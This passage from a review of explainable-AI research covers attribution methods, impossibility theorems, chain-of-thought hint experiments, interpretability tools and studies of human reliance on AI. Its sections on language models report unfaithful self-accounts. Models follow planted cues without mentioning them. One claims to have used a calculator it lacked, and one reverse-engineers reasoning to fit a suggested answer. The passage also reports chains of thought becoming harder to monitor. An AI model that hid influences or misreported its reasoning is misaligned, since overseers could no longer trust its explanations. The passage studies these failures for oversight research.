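These tests can rule a method out, but they cannot show that it is faithful. A method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would pass, because the noise would change whenever the weights did. Adebayo and colleagues described their work as a step towards stricter evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight-randomisation test to the maps of a new image model and finds that randomised weights produce very different maps. It takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what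 the model really sees, which is more than the test can support.

### When methods disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same output, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Krishna and colleagues examined it from the practitioner's side in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). In their review of explanation failures, *Why do explanations fail?* (2024), Bove, Laugel and colleagues report that methods can disagree about which inputs matter most, how inputs rank, and whether an input counted for or against the result. Such conflicts confused people in several user studies, including Krishna's. Some users then reject the system altogether, and others choose an explanation on questionable grounds, such as the method's popularity.

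As with the loan attributions, a conflict between explanations does not prove that either is false. Bove and colleagues note that LIME and SHAP can differ even when both are faithful, because they rest on different assumptions. Two runs of LIME on the same applicant may also differ, because it draws its altered copies at random. Two similar applicants may get very different explanations because the model treats them differently, and a faithful method should then show that difference.

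Agreement between methods is weak evidence that an explanation is true of the model. Several methods roughly multiply the gradient by the input, so they may all trace the same outline from the input whether or not the model relies on it. Bove and colleagues attribute the disagreement problem, where methods give conflicting explanations of the same decision, mainly to the lack of a settled definition of a good explanation. Without one, a practitioner with two conflicting explanations must work out what each method measures before judging whether either explanation is correct. Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that the party producing an explanation can also deliberately make it misleading.

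### What an attribution cannot guarantee

People often use attributions to predict what a model would do if an input changed. In one medical study, for example, researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria for a clinical trial had no effect on the trial's estimated survival benefit. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves that such inferences can be no more reliable than guessing.

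Two hypothetical lending models use only income. In the first, the score climbs steadily from 30 at an income of zero to 50 at £40,000, and continues to climb. In the second, it climbs from 30 to 60 at £30,000, then drops back to 50 at £40,000 and continues to fall. With zero income as the baseline, an applicant who earns £40,000 gets an attribution of +20 from either model, because her score is 20 points above the baseline score. A pay rise would raise her score with the first lender and lower it with the second, but she can't tell from the attribution which lender she is dealing with.

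The theorem generalises this example to attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline data. It is linear, in the sense used here, if an input's attribution depends only on that input's own function when the model is a sum of separate functions of each input.

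Suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours a model shows near the applicant, such as a score that rises with income or one that falls. The user may adopt any rule for drawing a conclusion from the attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the lowest probability, across all models with the first behaviour, that the rule correctly recognises that behaviour. Sensitivity is the same measure for the second behaviour. A coin toss scores ½ on both, which already reaches the limit, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee better results than a coin toss.

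The theorem has the following conditions.

- The input can vary over some range around the applicant's value, and some of the baseline data lie outside that range.
- The family of possible models is flexible enough to combine either behaviour inside the range with a simple function, made of two linear pieces, outside it.

Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet the second condition. The proof works much like the example of the two lenders. Changing how the model treats inputs far from the applicant's can produce any attribution without changing how it treats inputs close to hers.

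This result concerns the worst case, and it does not apply if the user knows that the model is linear. The gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in an input, even in models for which SHAP and integrated gradients offer no such guarantee. Ordinary training may also rarely produce models like those in the proof, in which case attributions would work better in practice than in theory.

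Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether explanation methods correctly describe a model's behaviour, using eight standard datasets, some tabular and others of images. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and took 20 test cases. Then they changed one input at a time, by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded how the model responded. These direct observations gave them a ground truth to check the explanations against. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing, both on whether raising an input would raise the output and on whether the output was sensitive to the input. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method tested was comparable to guessing.

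They also analysed a simple family of one-input models, axⁿ − x with the coefficient a drawn at random, which is too restricted for the main theorem to cover. With suitable baselines, the sign of a complete and linear attribution still gave the wrong direction more than a quarter of the time.

They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. A lender that wants to know whether a higher income would help an applicant can enter higher incomes and see how the score changes. This seems clearly better than inferring the answer from a SHAP value, though it requires access to the model, which applicants seldom have.

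### When is an explanation informative?

An explanation can be faithful to a model and still reveal almost nothing about it, because a trivial statement may be true. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) therefore measure how far an explanation narrows down what the model could be.

Start with the set of all models that a person considers possible. Keep only those that give the same output for the applicant as the real model, and call the remaining set F_predict. Then keep only those that would also produce the same explanation, and call that set F_explain. An explanation is non-trivial if the second step rules out at least one model. It is informative if

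Rad(F_explain) < Rad(F_predict)

where Rad is Rademacher complexity, which measures roughly how well the functions in a set can fit random noise. An informative explanation thus leaves a simpler set of possibilities, and not merely a smaller one.

By this standard, many popular methods fail on complex models. Gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, as are SHAP values if it could be any decision tree. The methods become informative under stronger assumptions, such as limited tree depth for SHAP or, for counterfactuals, a limit on how fast the model's output can change.

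Such assumptions help when the explanation is a gradient. Suppose an applicant learns that her score rises by 0.5 points for each extra £1,000 of income at her current income. If the score could be any smooth function of income, she can't reliably predict the effect of a £10,000 raise, since the curve could turn down just above her current income. Now suppose the lender also guarantees that the slope never changes by more than 0.02 points for each extra £1,000. The raise must then increase her score by between 4 and 6 points (0.5 × 10 ± ½ × 0.02 × 10²). Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose properties of this kind, or report explanations that hold throughout a region around the applicant.

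They began with the conjecture that a model must already be simple if every one of its decisions has a useful local explanation, and they regard their theorems as a first version of a proof. They conclude that, for complex black boxes, the usual local explanations provide no "tangible information whatsoever" about the decision function. That conclusion is too strong for some purposes. If a lender truthfully tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000, she learns something about the model that may matter a great deal to her, even though the set of possible models remains just as complex. The result matters more to an auditor, who wants to infer from a few explanations how the lender treats everyone else.

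*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, proves that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when two of the inputs are strongly correlated, as income and home value might be. Equally good models can then differ in which of the two they rely on. Roughly, a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change from one model to the next, and it can stay the same only if it is unfaithful to some models or leaves the two inputs unranked. The proof is four lines long, and a computer has checked it in the proof language Lean. The check confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions fit any particular lender's models.

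### How researchers and practitioners check explanations in practice

There is no shortage of ways to score an explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications that introduced or used automatic metrics, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. They classified them by, among other things, the quality each is meant to capture:

- parsimony, or how simple the explanation is
- plausibility
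- coverage
- fidelity, which is the closest to faithfulness
- continuity, or whether similar cases get similar explanations
- consistency
- efficiency

A high score for plausibility or efficiency is not evidence that an explanation is true of the model. A developer who can choose among 41 kinds of metric could therefore easily report an impressive score that doesn't measure faithfulness. The review covers only metrics that a computer can calculate and leaves out studies of whether explanations help people.

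In a paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, Moshkovitz and colleagues examined what explainability researchers work on. They collected 617 explainability papers from three major machine-learning conferences, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each one. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what they were trying to achieve, and 11% included a user study. A larger share, 56%, claimed to test faithfulness.

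These figures are based on what the papers claim, without judging the quality of the work, so the 56% may include some very weak tests. The researchers checked only 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. They also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. When they repeated the analysis on smaller samples from a computer-vision conference and a language-processing conference, user studies appeared in nearly 20% of the papers, but formal definitions were even rarer than in the main sample.

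They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc explanation methods. Eight (23.5%) had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct. Five of those eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched their expectations, and the other three were unsure. Of the 34, 44.1% had compared explanations with expert knowledge, the check that Oh and Jin criticise, and 35.3% had used a quantitative metric (respondents could choose more than one answer). When asked about difficulties, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

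The survey had so few respondents that each one accounts for about three percentage points. About 71% worked in academia, so the survey provides little evidence about banks or hospitals. People who like these methods may also have been more likely to respond, as Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge. About three quarters said the methods had helped them at least moderately, but it is hard to know how much weight to give that when so many were unsure how to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

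Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field should put definitions and evaluation ahead of new methods. Some people may object that the field is too young for this, since many existing methods are broken and would make poor foundations. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that they want clear goals and tests for future methods, not theorems about the present ones. Others may prefer quick, unrigorous methods that help practitioners now. The researchers accept that such methods can be useful but expect foundational work to achieve more in the long run, a prediction their surveys cannot support.

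A harder objection is that deep learning produced working methods well before any theory of why they worked. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning's progress was clear from rising accuracy on shared benchmarks, and that explainability has no equivalent measure. The conflicting faithfulness tests support this. But the lack of a benchmark is a better reason to build one than to develop fewer methods, since researchers would still need new methods to try on it. One of the paper's lead authors, Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, hopes the field will eventually find its own version of ImageNet, the image-recognition challenge that let computer-vision researchers agree on what counted as progress. Without clear definitions and tests, he finds it hard to say whether explainability research has made any meaningful progress.

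## Can large language models be explained, or explain themselves?

The explanation methods covered so far mostly concern models that return a score or a label. A large language model returns text, which it builds one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, and adds it to the input for the next step.

Suppose a lender gives a language model a 2,000-token application file and asks for a decision letter, and the model writes one of 400 tokens. A feature attribution explains a single number, such as the probability of one token, so explaining the whole letter takes 400 attributions and more than 800,000 scores. Many of these scores will be useless. In "we are unable to offer you a loan", the word "offer" follows mostly from the words just before it, so its attribution may well point to those words rather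 than to the applicant's debts. The refusal also is not located in any one token, since the model could have worded it quite differently.

The lender could ask for a one-word reply, "approve" or "refuse", and attribute the difference between the two probabilities to parts of the input. This uses the language model as an ordinary classifier, so all the difficulties already described apply. It also explains only the one-word reply, which may differ from the decision the model would reach in a full letter.

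Attributions are even less informative about an agent, a language model that takes actions such as searching a database or sending an email. The result of each action becomes input for the next. If an agent refuses the applicant after opening someone else's credit report, an attribution may correctly trace the refusal to that report, but it won't show what an investigator would want to know, which is why the agent opened the wrong file ten steps earlier.

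Researchers have therefore turned to the explanations that language models write themselves, and to the computations inside them.

### The model's own account

Many language models write a chain of thought, a readable passage of reasoning that comes before the answer. It is more likely to be faithful than an explanation requested afterwards, because the model uses it as input when producing the answer. The text can therefore be part of the computation, but it need not be. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied substantially from task to task.

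The most common test of a chain of thought is a hint experiment.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a cue that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the answer that the cue suggested.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the cue.

The acknowledgement rate is the share of the cases kept at step 3 in which the explanation acknowledges the cue. This procedure is a version of the planted-cause test for faithfulness, with the cue as the planted cause.

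Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023. By Young's account, they found that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert systematically shifted models' answers without ever appearing in the reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of cue on two reasoning models, which are trained specifically to write long chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the cue in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left the cue out tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so detail is not a sign that a chain of thought is complete. Chen and colleagues also found that further training on correct answers improved the rates only modestly before they levelled off. Where training led a model to exploit a cue for reward, the reasoning mentioned the cue less than 2% of the time.

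In March 2026 Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of cue. The five cues that added text changed the answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases. Young used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to assess whether the reasoning in each case relied on the cue. Young also scored the same cases by searching the reasoning for telltale phrases and sending only the cases without a match to a panel of three other language models.

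| Model | Acknowledged, by Sonnet's judgement (%) | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.6 | +7.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9 | 94.7 | +9.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0 | 71.9 | −9.1 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3 | 96.0 | +20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 94.8 | +20.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1 | 91.2 | +18.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 98.9 | +30.6 |
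| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8 | 75.1 | +12.3 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9 | 67.4 | +6.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9 | 80.2 | +23.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3 | 66.5 | +10.2 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 37.1 | −2.6 |
| All cases | 69.7 | 82.6 | +12.9 |

Changing the scoring method moves Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place to first. A phrase search counts any mention of the professor, while Sonnet classified whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A model's written reasoning can mention a cue and reject it even when the final answer follows it. DeepSeek-R1's 74.8% is nearly double the figure Chen and colleagues reported for it. Young attributes this to more explicit cues, a broader standard for acknowledgement, and possibly an updated version of the model. A score of "75% faithful" therefore means little without the cues and scoring rule behind it. Model size made little difference.

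Models acknowledged some kinds of cue far more often than others. By Sonnet's classification, they acknowledged 79.4% of the cues presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 53.9% of those presented as a professor's opinion. The lowest rate, 35.5%, was for a consistency cue, a statement that the model had picked the suggested answer in an earlier conversation. This is worrying because, in ordinary use, people often tell a chatbot what an expert thinks or what it wrote before, but rarely say that they have gained unauthorised access to information.

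But the figure for the consistency cue may be too low. Young counted every switch to the suggested answer as caused by the cue and ran each question without a cue only once, so we can't tell from the experiment how often answers switch by chance. Only 650 of 5,976 answers switched under the consistency cue. Under the weakest cue, which just moved the suggested answer to the top of the list, 186 switched. If that many also switched by chance under the consistency cue, then the cue didn't cause more than a quarter of the 650 switches, and reasoning that left it out in those cases was accurate.

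A user who sees only the final answer learns much less. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the cue, compared with 28.6% of the answers that followed them. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young thinks this suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that answers to multiple-choice questions are short and leave out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains. Either way, a company that hides the chain of thought also hides most of these acknowledgements.

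An incomplete chain of thought can still help someone who monitors many outputs for signs of misconduct, as Baker and colleagues argue in work that Young cites. Chains of thought may be getting less useful for this, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some evidence suggests that training can help. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a small demonstration in which two rounds of training on 800 questions raised a monitor's score from 0.47 to 0.82 on another 800. This was a single run on one small open model, and all the questions contained planted cues, so it does not show that the model's reasoning became more complete about influences nobody had planted.

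### Finding concepts inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability studies a neural network's internal computations to explain how it produces its outputs, without relying on what the model writes about itself. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to many unrelated things. Researchers usually attribute this to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them.

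A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes the activity at one layer of the language model, a long list of numbers x, and rewrites it as a sum of patterns:

x ≈ x̂ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activity, called a feature, and each a says how strongly that feature is present. There are far more features than neurons, but only a few are active at a time. In its basic form, training minimises

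‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

over a large amount of text. The first term penalises a poor copy of the original activity, and the second penalises using many features at once. A researcher then reads the passages on which a feature is most active and gives it a label. One feature might respond to passages about missed payments, for example. But training rewards only accurate copying and sparsity, so nothing guarantees that a feature matches a human concept, or that the language model makes any use of it.

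It is hard to check whether sparse autoencoders find the right features, because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by building artificial data from known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

Others have asked whether the features are useful. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect requests with harmful intent from the internal activity of Gemma 2, a small open model. They compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the raw activity fitted to labelled examples. They tested both on new datasets that included disguised requests of kinds absent from the training examples. The linear probe was almost perfect. A single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. About 20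 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new datasets. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

A linear probe fitted to the autoencoder's copy of the activity also did worse than one fitted to the original, which suggests the copy loses relevant information. After this and similar results elsewhere, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They still found the features helpful for spotting accidental patterns in their data, such as requests in one dataset that tended to end in brackets. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results on such tasks with simpler methods, so even this use may not need a sparse autoencoder.

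These results count against sparse autoencoders as detectors, but detection alone does not explain a model's answer. A linear probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, and it shows only that the information is present in the network, not that the model used it to produce its answer. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that Gemma may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case there was no such concept for the autoencoder to detect.

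### Tracing one answer

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps by which features lead to one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes how to construct one.

1. Train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates what a part of the network computes instead of just copying its activity. Together with the language model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, it forms a replacement model made of features.
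2. Run the prompt and record which features are active. Add error terms for whatever the replacement gets wrong, so that its output matches the original exactly on this prompt.
3. Hold the attention pattern fixed and calculate how much each feature contributes to every later one. With source feature s and target feature t, the contribution is aₛ × w, where aₛ is the activity of s and w is the strength of the connection from s to t. The contributions to a feature add up to its input.
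4. Remove the features and connections that matter least. This typically cuts the number of features tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. Label the remaining features and group those with similar meanings.
6. Suppress or boost a group in the original model, and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Without the error terms, the best replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. Adding the error terms makes the outputs match, but the two models may still reach them in different ways, so the last step is needed.

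Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had evidently identified the state as a step towards finding the capital, although the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

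Their best-known example is the sum 36 + 59. The graph showed two parallel calculations. One estimated the answer as near 92. The other worked out the last digit from the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The graph for the answer in that conversation showed the same two calculations and no carrying.

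This is a clear case of a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The method the model described is valid, so reading the explanation could not have revealed the mismatch. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums by a separate process that never required it to describe what it was doing. In the same way, the moral reasons a model states could differ from what actually produced its decisions. But the model explained the sum only after answering. If it had first written out the column addition and then read off the result, the written steps might have been how it reached the answer.

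Lindsey and colleagues also used graphs to examine reasoning written before an answer. In one problem the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph confirmed that it did so by calculating the square root of 64. In another it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. When the prompt included an answer that the user had supposedly worked out by hand, the model worked backwards from that answer. The suggested answer was 4, and a later step would multiply the cosine by 5, so the model gave the cosine as 0.8. Changing the suggested answer changed the reasoning to fit. A hint experiment can show that a cue altered an answer, and the graph also showed how the cue altered it.

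The researchers estimate that the method gives them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they try. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Because the method holds attention fixed, the graph for the cosine problem cannot show why the model attended to the user's answer. Each graph also explains only one token, so explaining the lender's 400-token letter would require 400 graphs.

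### Concepts that a model could put into words

More recent work helps to explain why a model's account of itself might be right about some things and wrong about others. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, a way of listing the words that a model is disposed to say, now or later, at a given point in its processing. They first calculate

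J = E[ ∂h_final / ∂h ]

where h is the model's internal state at some layer, and h_final is its state at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how a slight change in the first would alter the second. Averaging over a thousand prompts leaves the effects that hold in general and removes those peculiar to one context. To read a particular state, the researchers multiply it by J and apply the model's own final step, which turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

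Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became "6". Similar swaps on 50 two-step questions produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers of Opus 4.5. So a model can follow the steps of a calculation in the textbook order even if, as with 36 + 59, it does not do an individual addition in the textbook way.

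These patterns account for no more than 10% of the variance in the model's activity at any layer, but they largely control what the model can report. The researchers asked the model to think of an item in some category and name it, then tried to replace that item with another. When they swapped only the part of the representation that the lens captures, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the much larger remainder.

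Much of the model's work does not pass through these patterns. When the model was given a passage in Spanish, swapping the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" made it name French as the language of the passage. Asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked only to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens in all of these tasks, so its presence does not prove that the model is using the concept for a given task. The model could also break lines of text at the right width without any number appearing in the lens, although numbers appeared when it was asked how long the lines were.

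If this picture is right, a model may be able to give a fair account of the concepts it reasons with but have no access to the routine processing underneath. That would fit the addition example, though the Jacobian lens experiments did not test whether models' explanations are accurate. Gurnee and colleagues call the lens "an imperfect tool", partly because in its basic form it can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, such as "spider" but not "missed payments".

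### Learning about one particular output

A loan officer has a refusal letter from the lender's language model and the model's chain of thought, which mentions only the applicant's debts. The file also contains a note from a colleague who favoured refusal, and the officer wants to know whether the note influenced the model's output.

Suppose that notes of this kind decide 30 of every 100 such cases, and that the reasoning acknowledges the note in 21 of those 30, roughly the average rate that Young found. Leaving aside reasoning that mentions a note and rejects it, 79 chains of thought don't mention the note, and the note was decisive in 9 of those. If the reasoning doesn't mention the note, the chance that the note was decisive therefore falls from 30% to about 11%. At the 35.5% acknowledgment rate for consistency cues, it would fall only to about 22%. The officer is unlikely to know which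 rate applies to this model and this kind of note, so the chain of thought is some evidence that the note wasn't decisive, but not enough to clear the decision.

She can learn more by running the model with and without the note, preferably several times each, since the same prompt can produce different letters. If most of the refusals disappear without the note, it mattered, whatever reasoning the model produced. This is a hint experiment in reverse, and it works on a model that she cannot see inside. However, it can only test suspicions she already has, and the applicant cannot use it without access to the model.

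Attribution graphs and the Jacobian lens require access to the model's internal activity. The developer has that access, and so does a researcher with an open-weight model, but a customer who uses a commercial model over the internet does not. If the developer's graph traced the word "refuse" to features representing the colleague's opinion, and suppressing those features turned the refusal into an approval, that would be strong evidence that the note influenced this decision. Lindsey and colleagues warn that audits using their method have a significant chance of missing the computation that matters, so finding no such features would be only weak evidence that the note had no influence.

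## Do explanations help people notice when a system is wrong?

A loan officer who gets a recommendation from a model can err by accepting a wrong recommendation, which researchers call overreliance, or by rejecting a right one. An explanation helps her notice errors only if she rejects more of the wrong recommendations without rejecting more of the right ones. If it only makes her more suspicious, she will catch more errors because she rejects more recommendations overall, including right ones.

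Her overall accuracy can't settle the question. For yes-or-no decisions,

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

where p is the share of recommendations that are right, a is the share of right ones she accepts, and r is the share of wrong ones she rejects. Suppose the model is right about 80 of 100 applications, and she accepts 70% of its right recommendations and rejects 40% of its wrong ones. She then decides 56 + 8 = 64 cases correctly. If explanations persuade her to accept 80% of the right recommendations but reject only 30% of the wrong ones, she decides 64 + 6 = 70 correctly. Her accuracy has gone up by six points, yet she now catches six of the model's 20 errors instead of eight.

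### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, they scored 0.86 on a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, a simpler and more readable method, scored 0.77. The project also tried a system that learned readable rules. It was less accurate than the networks, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

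*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference abstract, reports that the researchers asked the doctors about this. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit could have sent patients with asthma home. Testing the model on more patients from the same records would not have exposed the danger, because those patients had received the same care.

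The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew ways to correct this, such as leaving patients with asthma out of the training data, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The project therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients. That model had learned the same rule about asthma, but the researchers could fix it by changing one weight.

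Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a more flexible readable model:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the predicted risk of death, g converts it to a different scale, and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one fact about the patient, such as age, changes the risk. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts. The model scored 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and a collection of decision trees (0.846). The asthma pattern appeared again, and an expert could delete or redraw the asthma term. The curves also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

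Readability probably prevented harm here, but the conditions were unusually good. The experts examined the whole model before anyone used it, and the rule contradicted something every doctor knows. The curves were the model itself, so they could not misrepresent it. Nobody measured how often experts would delete a sound pattern because it looked odd, which also matters in judging whether readability helps. A researcher who already suspected a problem with asthma could have tested a neural network for it by changing that one input, so the readable model was most useful for finding a problem that nobody had suspected.

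### Early experiments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments with 3,800 participants on how well people judge individual outputs, as a loan officer usually must. The models all made the same predictions, but they differed in how many inputs they had and whether participants could see how they worked. Participants who could see how a model with few inputs worked were better at predicting its output. They were no better at following it when that would have helped them, and seeing how a model worked made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers tentatively attribute this to information overload. A faithful explanation can therefore make mistakes harder to notice, perhaps because people study the rule instead of the case.

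Like the doctors, developers look for faults in the model as a whole, but they often use post-hoc methods instead of a readable model. Adebayo and colleagues tested this use in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained image models to rely on planted artefacts and asked whether explanations would reveal this reliance to someone who did not know what to look for. Feature attributions, concept-based methods and rankings of training examples all did poorly, especially when the artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions could also highlight an artefact that a model did not use, which might lead a developer to reject a sound model.

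Experts can also miss a system's errors, even when it explains its predictions. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them. Explanations therefore recovered only about two of the eleven points lost, and the confidence interval for that recovery, −2.7 to 7.2 points, includes zero.

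### What the pooled studies found

Meta-analyses combine experiments by expressing each result as a standardised difference, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the two working alone (effect size 0.23, 0.07 to 0.39). Neither giving explanations nor reporting the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

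People's skill at the task relative to the AI's mattered more. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. The AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%. Together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people who are bad at a task may be the least able to use an explanation to catch the AI's errors, even though they most need one.

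Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments with explanations to other experiments without them, and those experiments may have differed in other ways too. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, instead pooled comparisons made within experiments. Across 7,706 participants, people given AI advice with explanations did better than those given only the advice, by 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16). An average person with explanations would therefore do better than roughly 54% of people without them.

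Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, based on faults such as unclear random assignment or selective reporting. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) in those with a low risk. It was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the differences between these types were not statistically significant. Haag measured the share of correct decisions, so even a real improvement could have come from people accepting more of the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong.

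### Experiments that separate right advice from wrong

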